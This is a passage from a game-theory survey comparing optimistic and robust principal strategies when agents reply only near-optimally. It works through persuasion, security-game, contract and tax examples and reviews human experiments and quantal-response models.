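An agent that looks ahead will not give up more today than it can gain later, so with discount factor γ and a delay of D rounds, its slack is at most γ^D/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds brings the slack just below 0.01. The delay also slows the principal's learning. In security games with n targets, the method of Haghtalab and colleagues limits the principal's total loss over T rounds to order n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)), up to logarithmic factors, and the part due to the agent's foresight hardly grows with T.

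Haghtalab and colleagues also treat ties and near-ties differently. Their algorithms for security games must withstand any reply within the slack, including the most misleading one. But they measure the principal's loss against U*, with ties broken in the principal's favour, because this is the highest standard a principal can compete with. Breaking ties this way in the benchmark makes their task harder, whereas assuming that the agent's mistakes are favourable would have made it easier.

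### Guarantees and ceilings

A principal choosing a strategy can rely on the robust value because it is guaranteed, whereas the optimistic value is only an upper bound on what the principal can get.

The difference is greatest when a bad reply can make the principal's plan infeasible. *Robust Bilevel Optimization for Near-Optimal Lower-Level Solutions* (2019) treats δ as an uncertainty budget and requires the leader's constraints to hold for every reply within it. Suppose a grid operator sets prices and customers choose how much power to draw. A near-optimal reply that overloads a line makes the operator's plan infeasible, even if another near-optimal reply would not.

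Researchers may also have developed little theory about the optimistic value because it is too easy to compute, though this is a conjecture and not a reason they give. In finite problems, one can compute it by relaxing the incentive constraints of a familiar linear program by δ, and some strategy always attains it. Ease alone cannot be the explanation, since it made the optimistic version of exact ties popular. But with exact ties, the easy calculation usually also leads to a strategy that the principal can make safe with almost no loss of value. Researchers have also developed theory for cases where the optimistic value is hard to work out. Balseiro and colleagues needed new arguments to find how fast it grows with δ for a seller facing a continuum of buyer values.

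### How neglected the optimistic objective is

Lin and Chen make their remark just after comparing their work with Gan and colleagues' on Stackelberg games and Yang and Zhang's on persuasion. The remark is accurate for both, but too broad for contracts and auctions, where designers seeking the best δ-IC mechanism have long maximised the optimistic value under another name.

*On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (2022) studies both the favourable and unfavourable cases of an inexact reply in bilevel optimisation. The follower has to satisfy its constraints only to within a tolerance ε. This tolerance applies to the constraints rather than the follower's utility, but it has a similar effect because the follower's solution is no longer unique. In the favourable case the leader sets its two decisions as high as possible and earns their sum, while in the unfavourable case it sets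 them as low as possible and loses their sum. If both decisions had to lie between 1 and 2, for example, the leader would earn 4 in the first case and lose 2 in the second.

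## When an agent can be expected to err in the principal's favour

An agent willing to give up 0.01 of its payoff may help or hurt the principal, either on purpose or through carelessness. A principal who plans for the helpful case needs a reason to expect it. There are several such reasons, but each applies only in certain situations.

### Recommendations and defaults

Dütting and colleagues defend δ-IC contracts partly on behavioural grounds. They cite Carroll's (2013) argument that when the designer can propose an action, the agent may go along with it because finding the best action is complicated or because deviating is unpleasant.

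It makes sense for an agent to err in the principal's favour if checking the advice takes more effort than the agent could gain from it. In the persuasion example (prior 0.3, δ = 0.01), each purchase after "yes" under the optimistic scheme lowers the receiver's expected payoff by 0.01. If working out the true posterior takes effort worth more than 0.01, a receiver who trusts that the advice is nearly optimal does best to follow it, once that effort is counted.

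Repetition weakens the argument, because the receiver has to work out the posterior only once but can use the answer every time. If the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the accumulated gains offset it after 50 purchases. Receivers can also share the work, for example by reading a consumer magazine.

The argument also assumes that the receiver trusts the sender. A receiver who finds an offer too complicated and does not trust the sender will do what it would have done without advice. In this example it would not buy, so its inertia hurts the sender.

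Whoever sets the default can make inertia work in their favour. Suppose the seller automatically ships every item labelled "yes", and returning one costs the buyer slightly more than 0.01. Even a buyer who makes no mistakes now keeps items at a posterior of 0.495, so the optimistic scheme earns 0.606. But the buyer loses about 0.006 per round compared with never buying, so it will not sign up if it can foresee this loss and is free to decline.

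In some cases the principal controls the agent's choice rule directly. For example, a city might run the navigation app its drivers use. The quickest route, through a village, takes 20 minutes, and a bypass takes 21. If the app proposes the bypass whenever it is at most two minutes slower, the city is choosing the near-optimal reply it likes best, as in the definition of the optimistic value. Here δ is the longest delay drivers will accept before they ignore the app. A rival app that always shows the quickest route could reduce δ to almost zero.

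### Gifts and long relationships

Dütting and colleagues' second behavioural reason is that workers "gift" effort to their employers, an idea they trace to the economist George Akerlof. In the salesperson example with a sale worth 1, a bonus of 0.18 leaves the salesperson 0.01 worse off working hard than taking it easy. A salesperson who likes the firm might work hard anyway.

However, a worker who gives extra effort in return for generous pay may stop when the pay is no longer generous. The optimistic contract cuts the bonus from 0.20 to 0.18 because the firm expects this extra effort, but the cut may end it. The formal model doesn't capture this effect because it treats δ as independent of the principal's strategy.

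Another reason, which Radner studied in 1981, is that the principal and agent may meet many times. Suppose the agent gets 2 per round while both cooperate and 3 in the round when it first shirks, after which the principal stops cooperating and the agent gets 1 per round. Shirking in the last round gains the agent 1. Shirking one round earlier gains nothing overall, because the agent then loses 1 in the last round, and shirking earlier still is worse. Over 100 rounds, an agent who always cooperates therefore loses only 0.01 per round on average compared with its best plan.

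The agent's loss is small only when averaged over all rounds. In the last round it gives up a full 1, with no later rounds in which to benefit. A principal who foresees this will stop cooperating in the last round, which gives the agent a reason to shirk in the round before, and the same reasoning can end cooperation in every earlier round. An average slack of 0.01 also permits the agent either to cooperate or to shirk in the last round. The repeated relationship therefore explains why the agent loses so little by cooperating, but not why it accepts that loss.

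### Agents who avoid uncertain gains

Song (2022), in *Approximate Bayesian Implementation and Exact Maxmin Implementation*, points out that it is unclear why rational agents would settle for approximately optimal choices. Song's explanation is that agents are averse to ambiguity. Each agent is unsure how likely the others are to have any particular private information, and judges each option by the worst probability it considers possible.

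The designer can use this by setting payments so that a truthful agent gets the same payoff whatever the others report. Only lying then carries uncertainty. Suppose that telling the truth earns 0, and that a lie gains 1.02 or loses 1, depending on the others' reports. At equal odds, the expected payoff from lying is 0.5 × 1.02 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.01. If the agent thinks the chance of success could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51, the worst case is 0.49 × 1.02 − 0.51 × 1, or about −0.01. An agent that judges the lie by its worst case therefore tells the truth, and does not see itself as giving up any payoff.

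Of the reasons so far, this one gives the designer the most control over the direction of the "error", because the designer decides which option is safe. Song notes that a planner can even create ambiguity on purpose. But Song's result needs a stricter condition than δ-IC, namely that the gain from a lie is at most ε times the distance between the true and reported types. Plain δ-IC hardly restricts small lies. When one object is for sale, δ-IC allows a buyer's chance of getting the object to fall from 1 to 0 as the buyer's value rises, provided the rise is less than 2δ.

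Slack can be much larger in Song's sense than in the ordinary sense. Under the seller's menu of lotteries from the discussion of pricing, no buyer can gain more than 0.001 by choosing another option, so the menu's ordinary slack is 0.001. But a buyer who understates its value by a tiny amount gains almost a tenth of that amount, so the slack in Song's sense is about 0.1. That seller also has only one buyer, who has no other agents to be unsure about. Song's conditions fit large markets better, and Song shows that the competitive price mechanism meets the stricter condition in double auctions with many traders.

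### Buying the favourable reply

If the principal can observe the action and pay for it, it does not have to hope for a favourable mistake. Take a strategy and reply that attain the per-signal optimistic value. After each signal s, the reply is worse for the agent than the best action by some amount dₛ ≤ δ. The principal promises a payment of slightly more than dₛ if the agent takes the intended action. That action is now strictly best, so any agent who best responds will take it, however it breaks ties. The payments cost at most about δ, and the principal can count on

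per-signal optimistic value − δ

up to an arbitrarily small amount. The argument also works for average slack once the principal has split its signals so that each one leads to a single action. The payments then average at most about δ.

This guarantee assumes an agent who makes no mistakes. If the agent may also err by up to δ against the principal, the intended action must be better for the agent than every other action by more than δ, and the payment may have to rise to slightly more than 2δ. Starting from the classic optimum can then be cheaper, because the intended action is already a best response there. A payment just above δ is enough to make the agent choose it and secures almost U* − δ, even if the inducibility gap is zero. In the game with two actions that the agent values equally, the robust value is 0 without payments and 1 − δ with them.

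Whether the favourable reply is worth paying for depends on how far the optimistic value exceeds U*. In the persuasion example, the sender says "yes" with probability 0.606 and pays 0.01 each time the receiver buys, which leaves 0.606 × 0.99 = 0.600. This is exactly U*, so the payments use up the whole gain. By contrast, if an action is worth 1 to the principal and is always 0.001 worse for the agent than its alternative, a payment just above 0.001 raises the principal's payoff from 0 to almost 0.999. Since Lin and Chen bound the optimistic value by U* + Kδ/G, paying for the reply can only be profitable when K is larger than the gap G.

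Inducing the agent to take the principal's preferred action costs more when actions are hidden. The firm cannot observe its salesperson's effort, so it can pay only for sales. To make up a shortfall of 0.01, it has to raise the bonus from 0.18 to 0.20, which costs 0.014 in expectation because the chance of a sale is 70 per cent. In other settings the principal cannot pay the agent at all. For example, a prosecutor may not pay a judge to convict.

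### When the players' interests are opposed

In a zero-sum game every mistake by the agent helps the principal, because whatever the agent loses the principal gains. A principal who plays the classic optimum is therefore sure of at least U*, whatever the agent's motives, so the robust value equals U*. An agent whose response is within δ of optimal loses at most δ, so the principal gets at most δ more than it would from a best response, and the optimistic value is at most U* + δ.

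If the two players have the same payoffs, every mistake hurts both. The principal already gets the highest payoff in the game when the agent best responds, so the optimistic value is U*. A mistake can therefore raise the principal's payoff above U* only if the players' interests conflict to some degree. In most principal–agent problems their interests are partly aligned, and whether a mistake helps or hurts the principal depends on which actions are nearly optimal for the agent.

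### What experiments with people show

The most direct tests come from security games. In *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010) had 218 people play 2,960 games. The leader placed three guards at random among eight doors, and each subject tried to steal a treasure from behind an unguarded door. Subjects knew both sides' rewards and penalties, which ranged from −10 to 10 points. In the main experiments they started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents per point, earning $13.09 on average. Depending on the condition, they saw 0, 5 or 20 past guard placements, or the exact probability that each door was guarded.

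The experiment compared strategies built for different opponents. The classic strategy assumes an exact best response with favourable ties. A robust strategy allows any reply less than 2.5 points below the best one, which covered three or four of the eight doors. A worst-case strategy allows every reply. The table shows how they fared with one set of payoffs when subjects knew the exact probabilities:

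| Strategy built for | Leader's planned payoff | Leader's payoff at the worst door | Subjects whose choice gave the leader at least the planned payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 0.39 | −5.00 | 12.5% |
| Near-optimal reply | −0.36 | −4.58 | 70% |
| Any reply | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% |

Under the classic strategy, only one of the eight doors gave the leader the planned payoff, and five of 40 subjects picked it, the same share as random choice would give. The leader averaged −2.19, worse than both the worst-case strategy's guarantee and the −1.51 expected from random choices. A variant of the robust strategy averaged −0.33, but it also assumed that people lean towards thinking all of the leader's options are equally likely (an anchoring bias), so we cannot attribute the whole improvement to the slack.

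The results do not show that people are inclined to err against the leader. Pita and colleagues deliberately chose three of their four sets of payoffs so that small departures from the predicted reply would hurt the leader. In these three, the leader's average payoff from replies close to the predicted one was between −1.30 and −1.96. Subjects who cared only about their own points, and chose among doors worth nearly the same to them, would have hurt the leader about as much. In the fourth set, the game was zero-sum, so mistakes could only help the leader, and the robust strategy was the same as the classic one.

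The advantage of robust planning also depended on how much harm a mistake could do. In the one of three payoff sets where small departures did the least damage, the classic strategy averaged −1.5 when subjects knew the probabilities, significantly better than all the others tested. A robust variant with a different anchoring bias setting later averaged −1.35 with 40 new subjects.

The 30 per cent of subjects not counted in the table's 70 per cent chose doors at least 2.5 points worse for themselves than the best one, although they had been told the exact probabilities. A slack of 2.5 was too small for these subjects, so neither the robust nor the optimistic value at that slack describes their choices.

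In gift-exchange experiments, one subject offers a wage and another then chooses how much costly effort to supply. Higher wages usually bring more effort, although a selfish worker would always supply the minimum. This is evidence that agents deviate in the principal's favour when offers are generous, but a principal who maximises the optimistic value offers as little as the slack allows.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Responders often reject small offers. Turning down 1 out of 10 is a fairly small sacrifice for the responder, but it costs the proposer 9. Optimal commitments often resemble such an offer. Under the classic persuasion scheme the receiver gets 0, the same as without any information, and under the optimistic scheme it gets less. A receiver who resents this can refuse without losing anything.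 But rejecting a tenth of the money is a larger sacrifice than passing up a hundredth, and people might resent an unequal division of cash more than a slightly misleading label.

None of these designs isolates whether near-optimal errors help or hurt the principal. To do so, an experiment would have to offer people playing the agent two replies that are nearly equally good for them, one good and one bad for the principal, and vary which is slightly better for the agent.

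### Mistakes from limited observation

Some mistakes arise because the agent has to infer the principal's strategy from what it has seen. Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, model a follower who responds to the observed frequencies of the leader's past actions. They show that the leader's loss from the follower's inference is at most of order 1/√k after k interactions, and is smaller when the leader's strategy is less random.

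The tax game shows which way such mistakes go. Suppose a taxpayer has seen 20 returns and evades if the office audited fewer than a quarter of them:

| Office's audit rate | Chance that the taxpayer evades | Office's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.225 (optimistic, δ = 0.1) | 52% | 0.39 |
| 0.25 (classic) | 41% | 0.49 |
| 0.275 (robust, δ = 0.1) | 32% | 0.57 |

At the optimistic rate, the taxpayer makes the favourable mistake almost half of the time. That probability would have to be about 98 per cent for the optimistic rate to beat the robust rate's payoff of 0.89 from a taxpayer who stays within the slack. The robust rate also falls short of that payoff, because 20 observations are too few to keep the taxpayer's errors below 0.1.

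A principal can make its strategy easier to infer instead of assuming that the agent's errors will go in a particular direction. In a simulated driving study by Karabag and colleagues, people interacted with an autonomous car, and the car got higher payoffs from less random strategies, even though these would have been suboptimal against someone who knew the car's strategy exactly.

### Quantal response

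Quantal response, with choice probabilities proportional to exp(λ × payoff), lies between the best and worst cases. For utilities between 0 and 1, it fits within an average slack of

δ = (1 + log(λ|A|))/λ

Lin and Chen prove this by separating small mistakes from large ones. Let γ = log(λ|A|)/λ. The agent takes any given action that is worse than the best by γ or more with probability at most exp(−λγ) = 1/(λ|A|). There are at most |A| such actions, so the agent takes one of them with probability at most 1/λ, and in that case it loses at most 1. Otherwise it loses less than γ. Its expected loss is therefore at most γ + 1/λ, which is the formula above.

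The bound is cautious. With two actions and λ = 100 it gives δ = 0.063, but the agent's loss is d/(1 + exp(100d)) when one action is better by d, and this never exceeds 0.0028. The difference matters to a principal who uses δ for robust planning. The next table shows what the sender in the persuasion example earns from a quantal receiver with λ = 100. (In the judge version of the example, utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the choice probabilities are the same.)

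| Scheme | Posterior after "yes" | Chance of buying after "yes" | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, per-signal δ = 0.01 | 0.495 | 27% | 0.163 |
| Classic | 0.5 | 50% | 0.300 |
| Robust, per-signal δ = 0.01 | 0.505 | 73% | 0.434 |
| Best against this receiver | 0.523 | 99% | 0.568 |
| Robust, average δ = 0.063 | 0.740 | almost 100% | 0.406 |

A sender who knows λ gets 0.568, while one who knows only the formula's δ gets 0.406 because it plans for far worse mistakes than this receiver makes. With the tighter slack of 0.0028, the average robust scheme aims for a posterior of about 0.537 and gets 0.559, so most of the loss comes from the loose bound rather than from planning for the worst case.

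Quantal response does not support the optimistic scheme in this example for any λ. With two actions, the receiver takes the worse one less than half of the time. Plotted against the posterior, the chance of buying is an S-shaped curve, convex below 1/2 and concave above it. The highest line from the curve's left end therefore touches it above 1/2. So although quantal errors are random, the sender's best reply is to be cautious and always give the receiver a strict reason to buy.

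Quantal response has a mixed record as a model of human behaviour. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) proposed a robust alternative called MATCH, which limits the leader's loss from any follower mistake to β times the follower's own loss. If the follower's average loss is δ, the leader therefore loses at most βδ compared with an exact best response, for any δ. In the persuasion example, when the receiver refuses at a posterior of m, the sender loses 1 and the receiver loses 2m − 1, so β = 6.75 requires m to be about 0.574. The sender is then guaranteed 0.5225 − 6.75 × 0.01 = 0.455, which is the average robust value at δ = 0.01.

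In a comparison over more than 100 sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than planning for quantal response. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, then replaced expected value in the quantal response model with a weighted sum of a target's chance of being guarded, its reward and its penalty. With weights estimated from 33 people, the new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51 per cent of 100 test games, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response. Planning for the new model beat MATCH significantly in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost in one.

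A good model of behaviour can therefore be more useful than a guarantee. But when Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the new utility function and a carefully chosen β, the model led by only five to three, with no significant difference in the other 14. Against Israeli intelligence experts, who were more rational than the online workers in the other tests, the model still did better than a strategy that assumed perfect rationality, but its advantage over MATCH was smaller.

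The same data contain a hint about direction. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version in which the defender's reward and penalty also affected the attacker's choice:

| | Weight on the attacker's own payoff | Weight on the defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Penalty | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Penalties are negative numbers, so the positive weights mean that attackers slightly preferred targets where the defender had more to gain and less to lose, other things being equal. This would be a small error in the defender's favour. The evidence is weak, because the model fitted 51 per cent of test games without the additional weights and only 44 per cent with them. The safest reading is that these attackers paid little attention to the defender's payoffs.

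The estimates also suggest how large δ is for people. In the ordinary quantal model, λ was 0.76 per point. With eight targets and a 20-point scale, Lin and Chen's formula gives a slack of 7.6 points, although the average loss that this model predicts is at most about 1.3 points. Pita and colleagues chose a slack of 2.5 points, which lies between the two. With slack this large, small-slack approximations such as U* + Kδ/G are of little use.

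### Weighing the best case against the worst

A partial-cooperation model keeps both extreme cases and attaches a probability to each. The agent takes the near-optimal reply that is best for the principal with probability q, and the one that is worst with probability 1 − q. For a given strategy, the principal expects

q × (payoff from the best reply) + (1 − q) × (payoff from the worst reply)

At q = 0 this is the robust objective and at q = 1 it is the optimistic one.

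In the persuasion example with a per-signal slack of 0.01, the optimistic scheme beats the robust one only if q exceeds 0.594/0.606, the 98 per cent found earlier. The classic scheme is never the best choice, because it depends on the receiver's goodwill just as the optimistic scheme does but earns 0.600q instead of 0.606q.

More generally, suppose a safe strategy earns R, and a risky one earns B if the agent is favourable and W if not. The risky strategy is better when q is above (R − W)/(B − W). This threshold varies widely between the examples so far:

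| Problem | Safe payoff | Risky payoff if favourable | Risky payoff if not | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, δ = 0.01 | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0 | 98% |
| Tax audits, δ = 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 98% |
| Salesperson, δ = 0.01 | 0.546 | 0.574 | 0.164 | 93% |
| Menu of lotteries, δ = 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.2551 | 0.2466 | 40% |
| Job candidate with a nearly indifferent recruiter | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 4% |

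In the last two rows, the unfavourable cases are, respectively, a buyer who best responds exactly and a recruiter who refuses to offer the long-term contract. The thresholds in these rows are low because the risky strategy still earns nearly as much as the safe one when the agent does not cooperate. A principal can reasonably be optimistic in such problems with only a vague idea of the agent's motives, whereas it would need almost certain knowledge of them in the first three rows.

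With average slack, the sender can also choose a compromise. Consider schemes in which "yes" leads to a posterior m above 1/2 and "no" reveals the Bad state. A favourable receiver buys after every "yes" and uses its slack to buy occasionally after "no", which adds δ to the sender's payoff. An unfavourable receiver refuses with total probability δ/(2m − 1). The sender expects

μ₀/m + qδ − (1 − q)δ/(2m − 1)

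Apart from the constant qδ, this is the robust problem with slack (1 − q)δ instead of δ. As q rises from 0 to 1, the best posterior falls smoothly from 0.574 to 0.5. At q = 1/2 it is 0.550, and the sender expects about 0.500.

Both calculations assume that q is fixed for a given agent. The gift-exchange experiments suggest that q may depend on the offer, so that a principal who takes more for itself makes a favourable reply less likely. The optimistic scheme would earn the sender more than the classic persuasion scheme at any fixed q, but if q falls from 0.99 under the classic scheme to 0.97 under the optimistic one, the sender's expected payoff drops from 0.594 to 0.588.
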